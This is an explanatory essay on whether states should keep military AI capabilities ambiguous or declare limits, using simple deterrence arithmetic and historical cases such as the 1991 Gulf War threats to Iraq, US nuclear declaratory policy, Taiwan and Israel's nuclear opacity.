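# Strategic ambiguity and declared restraint in military AI policy

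## The two policies and what each is meant to achieve

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sift intelligence, advise commanders, steer drones, and attack or defend computer networks. Their governments can publicly declare limits on what they will let these systems do, or they can keep quiet and leave rivals to guess. Governments faced the same choice earlier over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and much of the reasoning for both policies comes from those cases.

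A government asked whether it will ever let a machine select human beings as targets can say yes, say no, or decline to answer. Governments hear this question often. In August 2026 the United Nations and the Red Cross urged countries to adopt bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it, though states dispute the exact definition. In December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called for a ban on such weapons when they are aimed at people. Some of the strongest military powers have been reluctant to commit themselves. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*,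 from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reported that China, Israel, Russia and the United States all refused to sign a joint declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026. Their refusal leaves open whether they would let machines select human targets.

Declaratory policy is what a state says publicly about when and how it would use a weapon. It can differ by design from the state's secret plans. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes an American strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of AI systems that would include both a detailed, largely classified framework for officials and a short public posture, "deliberately less specific", to shape what adversaries expect. Declaratory policy also differs from physical signals such as moving troops or ships. HCSS's *Deterrence Warning Messages* (2025), a guide for NATO, distinguishes these signals from formal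 warnings.

Strategic ambiguity means deliberately leaving others unsure what one has, what one would do, or what one's words cover. Declared restraint is a public statement that a state will not develop, deploy or use a given capability, or will do so only within stated limits. A disavowal is a declaration that rules out a particular use, and it binds only if it has the force of law. Two examples of declared restraint, neither of them a treaty, are the American promise of 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use and the understanding on human control of nuclear weapons that Presidents Biden and Xi reached in November 2024. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a study of AI in nuclear forces, cites both.

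### What a state can leave unclear

A government can be vague about its capability. It may decline to say whether the software on its drones works without a human at the controls, much as Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. A government can also be open about a weapon but vague about how it would respond to an attack. The United States is known to have nuclear weapons, for example, but it has not said whether it would use them in response to a chemical or biological attack.

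A policy can also be vague in how it defines its terms, which is easy to miss because the government seems to have stated its position. For example, a pledge that no machine will attack people without human control rules out little until someone defines control. It could mean that a person approves each strike, that a person approves an area and a time and lets the machine do the rest, or only that a person holds a switch that stops it. Lonergan (2025) points out in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that the United States and China have struggled to agree on what human control means for AI-enabled weapons.

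A state can be ambiguous about which military AI systems it has, what it would do with them, or how it defines its terms, and the remedies differ. Inspectors could in principle establish what a state has, but not what it would do, because that depends on a decision nobody has yet made. Clarifying definitions requires only a drafting committee whose member states want a clear text.

### The case for ambiguity

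Deterrence means convincing an adversary not to take an aggressive action. In *Grand Strategy*, McCallion (2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. The defender can make its defence good enough that an attack would fail, or threaten punishment heavy enough that even a successful attack would not be worthwhile. In either case, the adversary has to perceive that the defender has both the capability and the will.

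A simple rule captures the logic. Let *p* be the attacker's own estimate of the probability that it will suffer the punishment, *C* the cost of that punishment, and *G* what it would gain by attacking. Deterrence works when

*p* × *C* > *G*.

Suppose a government is considering seizing a neighbour's island, which it values at 10 in arbitrary units. The neighbour may have drones that can hunt landing troops without an operator, but it has never said whether it would use them. If it has them and uses them, the invader expects to lose 200. Leaving aside the neighbour's other defences, an invader who puts the chance of this at 10 per cent faces an expected loss of 0.10 × 200 = 20, twice the value of the island, and does not invade. Now suppose the neighbour renounces the drones. The invader does not entirely believe this and still allows a 2 per cent chance, but its expected loss falls to 4 and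 invading becomes worthwhile. The break-even point is 5 per cent. Supporters of ambiguity conclude that a small doubt is enough to deter when the possible punishment is severe, and that a disavowal gives up this deterrent.

They add that if the neighbour announces it will release the drones only when troops land on its main island, it also tells the invader that the smaller islands are safe to take. If it stays silent, the invader can't assume that any island is safe. But if the prize is worth 30, a 10 per cent chance that the neighbour will release the drones no longer deters the invader, because the expected loss is only 20. An explicit threat that the invader believed at 90 per cent would raise the expected loss to 180, easily enough to deter. Ambiguity therefore covers more provocations than a clear threat but deters each one less strongly. Lonergan, following the strategist Thomas Schelling,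 lists clear communication of the threat as a requirement of effective deterrence, which is awkward for anyone who relies on silence alone. The rule also omits the political scientist Scott Sagan's "commitment trap", in which a threat made to deter also pushes its maker to carry it out if deterrence fails.

The last part of the case concerns the state's own future choices more than its rivals. Leaders dislike tying their hands by making it hard or impossible to go back on a threat or promise, and they have more reason to dislike it when nobody knows what the technology will do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* illustrates this uncertainty with a 2017 survey of AI researchers. The average respondent thought it would be about 45 years before an algorithm could do mathematical research by itself, and answers ranged from about 15 years to almost 85. AI systems were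 proving new theorems in under ten. A government that had based a permanent pledge on the average forecast would have expected this ability decades too late.

A state that is unsure what military AI will do has a reason to keep its options open, but its rivals don't have the same reason to want it to. They are just as unsure what the technology will do, and they also don't know how the state will use it.

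### The case for restraint

The argument for declaring limits begins with a rival that has no plan to attack anyone. It worries that it may face the drones anyway, and it can hedge, by building defences or drones of its own. Let *q* be its estimate of the probability of facing the capability, *L* the extra loss it would suffer if it were unprepared, and *H* the cost of hedging. It hedges when

*q* × *L* > *H*.

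Suppose a rival stands to lose 500 and can arm as a hedge at a cost of 20. With no statement to go on, it puts the probability of the loss at 10 per cent, so it expects to lose 50 and pays for the hedge. If a disavowal lowers that estimate to 2 per cent, the expected loss falls to 10 and the hedge is no longer worth buying. If the rival only half believes the disavowal, its estimate might fall only to 6 per cent. The expected loss is then 30, and the rival still arms. On these figures, declared restraint achieves nothing unless it brings the rival's estimate below 4 per cent, where the expected loss equals the cost of the hedge.

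The threshold falls as the feared loss grows. At a loss of 5,000 it is 0.4 per cent, and hardly any declaration could bring a suspicious general staff below that. This leads to worst-case planning, or preparing for the most dangerous thing a rival might have or do because its capability or intention is unknown. The political scientist Robert Jervis gives the example of the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. The two camps could have agreed on every estimate of Soviet intentions and still disagreed about what to build. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan.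 The memorandum recommended building after comparing the outcomes if Britain built, if Russia built, and if both did, but it left out the case in which neither did.

The main drawback of such hedging, more than its expense, is that it can provoke other states. Jervis's article is the standard account of this problem, the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony. A country that builds autonomous drones as insurance against its neighbour's drones makes the neighbour less safe in the same way. Jervis called the resulting pattern the "spiral model". As *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later reappraisal, explains it, states that want only security can still end up competing, which harms their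 relations.

Jervis argues that states cooperate more readily when mutual restraint brings larger gains, when exploiting the other side brings smaller ones, when being exploited does less harm, and when each expects the other to hold back. Declared restraint works mainly by strengthening that last expectation. Jervis acknowledges that leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a sincere promise may lapse. He also warns that a state too alert to the security dilemma may mistake an aggressor for a frightened neighbour, which is how he explains British policy towards Hitler. Credibility is the hard part for AI too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) finds it difficult for a state to commit credibly to restraint when everyone is certain that it alone will obtain powerful new capabilities.

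In the two examples, the same 10 per cent doubt deters the aggressor and leads the nervous neighbour to buy weapons, and a government often cannot tell which of the two it is dealing with. A state can try to keep *p* high for an invader while lowering *q* for everyone else by saying that it will use the drones only if attacked. Lonergan, again drawing on Schelling, treats this sort of reassurance as part of deterrence, because a threat works only if the adversary believes that it will escape punishment by complying. She worries that AI could undermine this assurance. If a state delegates decisions to software and cannot easily take them back, or if its rival merely suspects this, a promise to spare those who comply is less credible.

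### Why limits on AI are hard to observe

Both policies depend on what a rival believes, and a rival has more evidence about warheads than about software, because missile silos are large and fixed in place. As Lonergan says, AI resembles electricity more than a nuclear warhead, since it is a general-purpose technology that goes into other things and not a weapon in itself. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) gives examples of how little separates civilian from military use: developers could adapt a medical diagnosis model to battlefield triage, or a customer support model to intelligence analysis. The easier the conversion, the less a rival can infer from seeing the civilian version.

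Nuclear inspectors can also look for the distinctive particles scattered by centrifuges that enrich uranium for weapons, which instruments can detect from some distance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no obvious equivalent for AI, where inspectors might instead need access to source code, chips or the models themselves. Data centres are at least visible, and Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers them reasonable to monitor under a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. But the same cluster of chips may serve a commercial product, an intelligence agency and a weapons programme. To find out which, a monitor would have to learn things that the host has good reason to hide, such as how quickly it can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Better algorithms also get more out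 of the same chips, so a limit on computing power becomes less effective over time.

States have struggled with easier problems than this. Daley recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required intrusive inspection.

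Autonomous weapons can also change quickly. A government may review a weapon, find that it stays within the declared limits, and say so honestly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on autonomous systems, describes how an update, retraining or continued learning in the field can then alter the weapon's behavior, so that the system in use is no longer the one the lawyers reviewed.

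A drone that needs a person's approval before each strike may look identical to one that does not, and a software change can turn the first into the second overnight. A declaration gives a rival who knows this little reason to lower *q* much.

The same opacity is a problem for governments that prefer ambiguity. They want *p* to stay high, which requires rivals to take the unseen capability seriously, but Lonergan notes that secrecy makes it especially hard to signal an AI capability by revealing or brandishing it. A state can't display a targeting algorithm the way it can parade a missile through its capital, and publishing enough detail to frighten an adversary may also show that adversary how to defeat the algorithm.

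## American threats against chemical and biological attack since 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, everyone knew the United States had nuclear weapons, but Washington left Iraq unsure whether it would use them in response to a chemical or biological attack. James Baker, then secretary of state, coined the term "calculated ambiguity" for this approach. Supporters of ambiguity still cite the war as proof that such doubt deters, and American officials built a lasting policy on it.

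### The warning to Iraq

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, and by December an American-led coalition was preparing to drive it out. At Camp David on 24 December, President George Bush and his advisers discussed how to respond if Iraq used chemical weapons. In their joint memoirs, Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, recall that nobody proposed a nuclear response and that Bush rejected one even as retaliation. They kept this private because they saw no point in undermining any deterrent effect that Iraq's uncertainty might have. Secretary of State James Baker agrees in his own memoirs, and adds that Bush thought the best deterrent was a threat to overthrow the Iraqi government. Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, combined these accounts with the same officials' public statements.

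On 9 January 1991 Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that the United States would not tolerate the use of chemical or biological weapons or the destruction of Kuwait's oil fields, and that he would hold Saddam directly responsible for terrorism against any coalition member. He warned that the American people would demand "the strongest possible response" to such acts and that Iraq would pay "a terrible price". The letter did not mention nuclear weapons.

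Baker met Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva the same day. He told Aziz that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, Americans would demand vengeance and had the means to exact it, and the coalition would then aim to eliminate the Iraqi regime as well as free Kuwait. Baker did not explicitly threaten a nuclear response, but he later wrote that he had deliberately left the impression that tactical nuclear retaliation was possible.

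Other officials found it harder to stay vague. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition forces, had secretly proposed telling Baghdad that the United States would answer chemical weapons with nuclear ones. The administration decided against this, but on 30 January Schwarzkopf told a press conference that if Saddam used weapons of mass destruction, the rules of the campaign would probably change. The Marine commander, Walter Boomer, promised "something worse, something terrible", and later admitted that he had made it up. Vice President Dan Quayle came close to ruling out chemical or nuclear retaliation, saying he could not imagine Bush choosing it under any circumstances, but added that one never rules options out. Bush himself remained vague. Asked on 5 February about a chemical attack, he said Saddam should think very carefully, and left the rest to "a very fuzzy interpretation".

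### Whether the warning worked

Iraq did not use chemical or biological weapons against the coalition. Researchers who study deterrence usually have to guess why an attack did not happen, but here Iraqis offered a reason. General Wafiq al-Samarrai, who had headed Iraqi military intelligence, later said that Saddam's advisers had told him very clearly that the Americans would reply with nuclear weapons, and that Saddam thought the consequences too severe. In 1995 United Nations inspectors forced senior Iraqi officials to admit that Iraq had built biological warheads for its Scud missiles. The officials said they had not used them because of the warning of 9 January.

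Sagan gives three reasons to doubt the Iraqi accounts. Iraq wanted foreign sympathy by then, above all in the Arab world, and the story presented it as a victim of nuclear threats. The regime also had to explain its restraint to its own commanders, and claiming to have spared the Iraqi people a nuclear holocaust sounded better than admitting it had feared for its own survival. Finally, the letter had warned against three things, and Iraq did two of them: Saddam ordered terrorist attacks on American targets, and Iraqi forces set fire to the Kuwaiti oil fields.

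The oil fires and the terrorism are the strongest of these objections, because they concern what Iraq did, while the others only suggest why Iraqis might lie. But they don't prove that the nuclear hint failed. Saddam may have thought that no president would use a nuclear weapon over burning oil but that one might over gassed soldiers, in which case the same letter could deter one act and not the other. A bigger problem is that Baker delivered the nuclear hint and the open threat to the regime in the same conversation. Nobody can now tell which of them Saddam feared, or whether either changed his mind, and Sagan concludes that the effect of the nuclear threats is unknown.

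Other evidence that Saddam feared a nuclear attack shows a danger in encouraging that fear. In April 1990, before the invasion, he told visiting American senators that his commanders had standing orders to fire chemical weapons at Israel if an atomic bomb struck an Iraqi city and they heard nothing from their superiors. Iraqi authorities later claimed that a special Scud unit, with 25 biological and 50 chemical warheads, could fire on its own authority if nuclear weapons destroyed Baghdad. Such an arrangement depends on officers in the field recognising a nuclear explosion, and an Iraqi officer with authority to launch could have mistaken a large conventional explosion for a nuclear one. On 28 January 1991 American aircraft hit an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the blast was so large that the Soviets and the Israelis asked Washington whether it was nuclear. Ten days later a British commando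 saw a huge conventional bomb explode and reported over an open radio that the Americans had "nuked Kuwait".

### From a wartime bluff to a standing policy

American officials saw the Gulf War as a success for ambiguity. In March 1996 Defense Secretary William Perry told senators that the United States chose not to specify how it would respond to a chemical attack, except that the response would be "absolutely overwhelming" and "devastating". His successor, William Cohen, said in November 1998 that ambiguity about nuclear weapons added to American security by keeping anyone who might use chemical or biological weapons "unsure of what our response would be". Defenders of the policy also argued that the United States had given up both kinds of weapon by treaty and so could not reply in kind.

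The policy seemed to conflict with a 1995 promise by the United States not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement meant to stop the spread of such weapons, unless they attacked alongside a nuclear power. Officials reconciled the two through an exception that the promise did not mention, based on the legal doctrine of belligerent reprisal. This doctrine allows a state to answer the breach of one agreement by breaching another, if its response is proportionate and necessary to stop the unlawful act.

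Officials also repeatedly departed from stated policy in peacetime. In April 1996 a Pentagon official, Harold Smith, called the B-61 nuclear bomb the "weapon of choice" for destroying a suspected chemical weapons plant in Libya. After an outcry, Pentagon spokesmen had to abandon ambiguity and say publicly that no one was considering a nuclear strike on the plant. In March 1998 General Eugene Habiger, the head of Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction. He then tried to restate the policy correctly, but the press reported his first statement.

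### The commitment trap

Sagan thinks such slips are dangerous because of what makes a threat believable in the first place. He lists five components of credibility:

1. the interests that the threatening state has at stake
2. the military cost it would suffer if the adversary hit back
3. its leader's general reputation for toughness or weakness
4. how legitimate the world would think the action
5. the damage to the leader's and the country's reputation if the threat proves empty

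Before Bush sent his threatening letter, Saddam could already form a view of American interests in the Gulf, his own ability to retaliate, Bush's character and the likely world reaction to a nuclear strike. The letter was poor evidence about any of these, because Saddam knew that leaders exaggerate in a crisis. But it could give Bush a new reason to act, since a president who makes a threat and then does nothing looks like a bluffer.

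A threat gains credibility by making the president more likely to carry it out. If *a* is the probability of a chemical attack and *r* is the probability that the president answers one with nuclear weapons, the overall chance of nuclear use is *a* × *r*. Suppose that without a threat *a* is 20 per cent and *r* is 5 per cent, so the chance of nuclear use is 1 per cent. If a threat halves *a* to 10 per cent but raises *r* to 20 per cent, that chance doubles to 2 per cent. A threat reduces the risk of nuclear use only if it cuts *a* by a larger factor than it raises *r*.

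This is the commitment trap. Sagan does not claim to know the real numbers, but he expects that the first use of a nuclear weapon since 1945 would push other countries to build their own. He would give up some deterrence to avoid that. He wants the United States to say that it does not need nuclear weapons to punish a chemical or biological attack, and to promise "certain, swift, and devastating" conventional retaliation.

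The Gulf War is a problem for the theory. Bush had privately decided against using nuclear weapons, so if al-Samarrai was right, a bluff deterred Iraq without making a nuclear strike more likely. Sagan answers that the bluff worked only while it was secret. Now that Bush and Baker have published it, he argues, a future president will have to threaten more explicitly to be believed, and will be more tightly bound to carry out the threat.

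His main historical example is the Cuban missile crisis. On 4 September 1962 President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba, and on 13 September he said that if Cuba acquired the means to attack the United States, "the United States would act". Both statements were vague and came too late, because Moscow had already decided to send the missiles. When American intelligence discovered them in October, Kennedy told his advisers he should have said in September that he didn't care. But since he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger. He then made a much more explicit threat, which would have covered a missile fired by accident. On 22 October he announced that he would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States, requiring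 full retaliation against the Soviet Union.

### Can a vague threat trap anyone?

The French strategist Bruno Tertrais does not think that such threats would trap a president into using nuclear weapons. In 2009 he asked why there should be a trap when nobody has promised a nuclear response, and said he could not believe that a president would make the gravest military decision since 1945 for the sake of reputation. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on No First Use* (2009) quotes this reply and notes that Tertrais himself relied on reputation elsewhere in the same argument. He had warned that if the United States promised never to use nuclear weapons first, its allies might doubt its protection and build their own. If American credibility with Japan matters that much, a president might well feel pressure to respond with nuclear weapons after a chemical attack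 on Japan.

The Cuban case partly supports each of them. Kennedy felt bound by his words even though they were vague, which is evidence against Tertrais. But he had promised only that the United States would act, and a naval blockade counted as acting. His staff also drafted a speech announcing an air attack on Cuba, but he never gave it. A more specific threat would have made it harder for him to choose the blockade.

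*The “Commitment Trap” Revisited* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024) reports an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans read about a fictional crisis where North Korea prepares a chemical attack. Depending on the version, the president made no threat, promised an overwhelming response with "all military options" on the table, or explicitly threatened nuclear retaliation. North Korea then attacked Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops, and the president responded with either nuclear or conventional weapons. Respondents approved of a conventional response about as much after the vague threat as after no threat, but less after the explicit one. After the vague threat, the president lost more support by using nuclear weapons than by responding conventionally. In a smaller follow-up, people rated nuclear use about as likely after the vague threat as after the explicit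 one, which suggests that respondents had understood the vague threat to include nuclear weapons.

The experiment leaves out foreign governments, whose opinion a president also has to consider, and presidents may believe in a penalty that voters would not impose. Still, it is good evidence for Tertrais as far as the American public goes. It also creates a difficulty for him, because if a president can let a vague threat lapse without penalty, an adversary who understands this has less reason to fear it. Any nuclear arsenal would still deter just by existing, because nobody can be certain what its owner will do, and Sagan expects that deterrence to survive even under his conventional-only policy. But a vague threat is weaker than a machine set to launch automatically, to the extent that it leaves the president free to back down.

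So ambiguity avoids the trap best when it adds least to deterrence, and only while everyone keeps to the agreed wording. Once a general says that nuclear weapons "will be used", the threat is explicit, and Smetana and colleagues found explicit threats damaging to abandon.

### The policy since 2010

The Obama administration narrowed the ambiguity in its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the periodic statement of American nuclear policy. It promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even if they used chemical or biological weapons. The promise did not cover states that had nuclear weapons or were violating the treaty. The administration wanted to reward countries for staying non-nuclear.

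The economist Sandeep Baliga argued that the new wording changed nothing. No world government enforces a posture review the way courts enforce private contracts, so the review is what game theorists call cheap talk: a message that carries no penalty for the sender and binds nobody. Cheap talk can still inform when different kinds of sender would want to send different messages, but Baliga thought an aggressive United States and a peaceable one would send the same message. Both would want other countries not to arm, so both would say whatever made arming least likely, and other countries would learn nothing from it.

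The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Cheap talk and nukes*, objected that if such statements were useless, governments would not bother to make them. He suggested treating a government as many people rather than a single player. A stated policy becomes the default, it strengthens some officials against others in later disputes, and changing it has consequences. One of his readers added that the review also guides military planning, including what the armed forces build and whom they train. These points suggest that the 2010 promise had some force, though they don't show that Iran or North Korea believed it. Baliga's argument also applies to threats. If a president's words have no consequences for the speaker, then hinting at nuclear retaliation should impress an adversary no more than renouncing it. Sagan's commitment trap exists only because such statements do have some consequences.

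Later reviews kept the core policy that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances" to defend its vital interests or those of its allies and partners. In 2018 the first Trump administration added that these circumstances could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on civilians, infrastructure or the systems that control nuclear forces. The Biden administration's 2022 review called deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental role" of nuclear weapons but did not make this their only role. According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, both reviews left room for using nuclear weapons first in response to a non-nuclear strategic attack.

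The second Trump administration has not written a formal posture review. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told a Senate committee in March 2026 that he thought the declaratory policy of the first Trump term was "very good" (Arms Control Association, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). In August he and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, confirmed that the public wording would stay the same. They also said a separate review would recommend more options for limited nuclear war, which probably means more types of short-range, lower-yield weapon. Colby said the government would not release this review to the public (Breaking Defense, 2026). On 24 November two Democratic senators urged the Pentagon to drop the plans, arguing that leaders may see smaller weapons as more usable (Wilkins, 2026, *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical"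 Nuclear Weapons*). An adversary may now think an American nuclear response more likely, even though the declared policy is unchanged, because it also watches what the Pentagon buys.

### Reassuring allies

The best argument for keeping the policy is that America's allies want it. Costlow (2021), in *Believe It or Not*, recounts that the Obama administration twice considered and rejected a more restrictive declaration, partly because Japan, South Korea, Britain, France and Germany objected. Allies close to Russia, China or North Korea are the most likely victims of a large chemical or biological attack, and they want the aggressor to fear the worst possible response. Costlow says that ambiguity makes an aggressor gamble both that the United States will not use nuclear weapons and that the attack will succeed against American conventional forces. Disavowing nuclear use would remove the first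 gamble.

Costlow also tested whether disavowals bring the benefits their supporters expect, such as lower tensions and less fear of a first strike. He looked at four no-first-use pledges: the Soviet, Chinese and Indian ones on nuclear weapons, and a 1928 Soviet one on chemical weapons. He found that the benefits were almost entirely missing because the rivals concerned never fully believed the pledges. This is a serious problem for declared restraint, but it also weakens Costlow's own case. A rival that disbelieves an American pledge will go on fearing American nuclear weapons, so the pledge should do little to weaken deterrence. The damage would come from allies, if they believed the pledge.

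Others doubt that the United States still needs to hint at nuclear use. Mazzone (2024), in *The Illogic of US Nuclear Declaratory Policy in Today's Strategic Environment*, points out that the United States first adopted this policy when the Soviet army heavily outnumbered NATO's forces in Europe, whereas NATO now has the stronger conventional forces. He also worries that Russia would hear a nuclear threat meant for China during a war over Taiwan, and might conclude that the United States was too busy in Asia to take risks in Europe.

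### Ambiguity for two audiences

The United States does not say whether it would fight if China attacked Taiwan. The Strategist's *The false dichotomy between strategic clarity and dual deterrence on Taiwan* (2020) distinguishes this ambiguity from its purpose, "dual deterrence", which is to discourage China from attacking and Taiwan from provoking a war by declaring independence. A firm guarantee might deter China better, but it creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks or fewer precautions when someone else will bear some of the consequences. Mazzone cites a study in which Taiwanese people became more supportive of formal independence after seeing evidence of American military aircraft near the island.

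*Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment*, a game theory paper, models a great power deciding whether to protect a smaller state against a rival. Neutrality invites the rival to attack, while a guarantee leads the smaller state to spend less on its own defence. In the model, the policy that deters best is ambiguity in a sense named after Daniel Ellsberg, who showed that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones. If the United States announced that it would toss a coin, both China and Taiwan would put the chance of American help at 50 per cent. If it gives them no odds, each can prepare for the answer it likes least, so China is deterred as if the Americans would come and Taiwan arms as if they would not.

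The result depends on both audiences being pessimistic, and they may not have been in July 1914. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, would neither promise Germany that Britain would stay neutral nor give France and Russia a firm guarantee. Benson, in *Constructing International Security*, calls this perhaps the most famous vague commitment to be blamed for a war. If Germany hoped that Britain would stay out while France and Russia hoped that it would come in, ambiguity emboldened both sides. The result also depends on the great power being sufficiently stronger than its rival. As China approaches American strength and can offer Taiwan guarantees of its own, the United States does better to commit itself, giving up some deterrence to keep Taiwan from changing sides. Ambiguity may also preserve less freedom than expected. Modern War Institute's *The Corcyra Dilemma* suggests that a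 Chinese attack could itself raise the value of the commitment, making it harder for Washington to stay out, much as happened to Kennedy over Cuba.

The United States gains from both pessimists over Taiwan because they expect opposite things. A state that declines to rule out some military use of AI would need a similar pair of audiences to claim the same advantage. The government in the earlier drone example lacks one, because the would-be invader and the nervous neighbour expect the same thing, which helps the government with the invader but hurts it with the neighbour.

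An ally that relied on those drones would be more like Taiwan, since doubt about them might make it spend more on its own defence. But Taiwan is restrained by doubt about whether the United States would fight at all, and Washington can leave that open while stating plainly what its machines may and may not do.

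## Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons and Iraq's non-existent ones

When Washington threatened Iraq, it left open what it would do with weapons that everyone knew it had. For almost sixty years, Israel has officially left open whether it has nuclear weapons at all, a policy that historians call nuclear opacity. In the years before 2003, Saddam Hussein also kept other countries guessing about his weapons, although by then he had none, and his policy ended in an American-led invasion.

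### The "textile factory" at Dimona

In 1958 Israel secretly began building a nuclear site near Dimona, in the Negev desert. An American diplomat noticed the construction from an Israeli helicopter early in 1960 and asked what it was. His escort from the Israeli Finance Ministry said it was a textile factory. According to CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026), Israeli officials still use the phrase "textile factory" to hint at the weapons, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu did so in a speech in July.

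By December 1960 American intelligence knew what the site was for. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) explains why Washington found it hard to object. (Avner Cohen is the best-known historian of the Israeli programme, and William Burr works on declassified nuclear documents at the National Security Archive.) Israel was small and friendly, its larger neighbours vowed to destroy it, and the United States had never formally guaranteed its borders. But President Kennedy feared a world of 20 or 30 nuclear powers within a decade or two, and if the United States could not restrain Israel, it would have trouble restraining the Germans.

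Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, settled for annual American inspections at Dimona. The inspectors never found the underground plant that made plutonium for bombs. Officials walled off the lift to it before each visit, according to a 2024 Israeli television documentary cited by CNN. Israel reached the nuclear threshold by late 1966 but decided not to test a weapon. In January 1968 the State Department still officially held that Israel had not started a weapons programme.

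### What it means to "introduce" a weapon

Israel had promised since 1965 that it would not be the first country to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, tried to find out what this meant while negotiating the sale of F-4 Phantom jets with the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin. He hoped to get Israel to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in return for the jets. Warnke took "introduce" to mean having the weapons physically present, but Rabin said that a state introduced them only by testing and publicly declaring them. Warnke said years later that this answer made him realise Israel already had the bomb. The two governments completed the sale with an exchange of letters in which each kept its own interpretation (Burr and Cohen, 2014, *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969*).

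The Nixon administration, which took office two months later, argued over whether to press Israel on this. Most senior officials wanted Israel to sign the treaty and accept Warnke's definition, and some wanted to hold back the Phantoms until it did. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, warned that doing nothing "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel". Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was less sure. He wrote in a draft memorandum that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself", and that keeping Israel's weapons from becoming an established international fact might be close to what the United States really wanted.

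Nixon refused to use the jets as leverage. On 29 July 1969 two of his officials asked Rabin to confirm that not introducing nuclear weapons meant not possessing them, and Rabin avoided answering. Nixon then met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone on 26 September. Nobody has found a record of what they agreed, but Kissinger later reminded Nixon that he had urged Meir to make "no visible introduction" of nuclear weapons and not to start testing. Nixon had in effect adopted Rabin's definition of introducing nuclear weapons.

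Rabin then promised that Israel would not "become a nuclear power". Kissinger asked him how a nation could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons, and Rabin said only that his government preferred its own wording. Kissinger admitted to Nixon that he did not understand the preference but advised him to accept it because it sounded like the treaty's language. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel had no intention of signing the treaty. The White House stopped the Dimona visits without telling the lower-level officials who ran them, and as late as May those officials thought they could revive the visits, according to the History News Network.

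Israel's formula was vague about its definitions, and it lasted because Israel and the United States both wanted it that way. Israel could say it had kept its word, and the United States could go on asking other countries to give up the bomb. In 1975 the State Department would not tell Congress, even in a classified hearing, that it agreed with the CIA that Israel had nuclear weapons.

### What opacity has gained for Israel

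Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists put Israel's arsenal at 90 warheads in November 2026, the same figure as in 2021, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's nuclear arsenal in focus amid questions over Dimona construction*. Any government thinking of destroying Israel has to take such estimates seriously, so Israel gets much of the deterrence of a declared arsenal. Not declaring the weapons has also spared it many of the likely penalties. CNN notes that an admission might trigger American sanctions or embargoes meant for countries that seek the bomb, and American military aid to Israel is worth nearly $4 billion a year. The United States has also protected Israel at international conferences on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Every president since Bill Clinton has reportedly signed a letter saying that arms control efforts would not target Israel, according to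 Beyond Nuclear International (2024), an anti-nuclear group.

Supporters of opacity also say it has held back a regional arms race. Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, told CNN that if Israel announced its weapons, other countries in the region might feel more pressure to follow.

The explanation for this benefit has to be political, because hardly anyone doubts that Israel has the bomb. In December 2006 its prime minister, Ehud Olmert, listed Israel with America, France and Russia while talking about nuclear weapons on German television. In June 2026 the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told Congress he thought most of the world assesses that Israel has nuclear weapons. A test or a declaration would force neighbouring governments to respond in front of their own generals and voters, whereas they can ignore an undeclared bomb.

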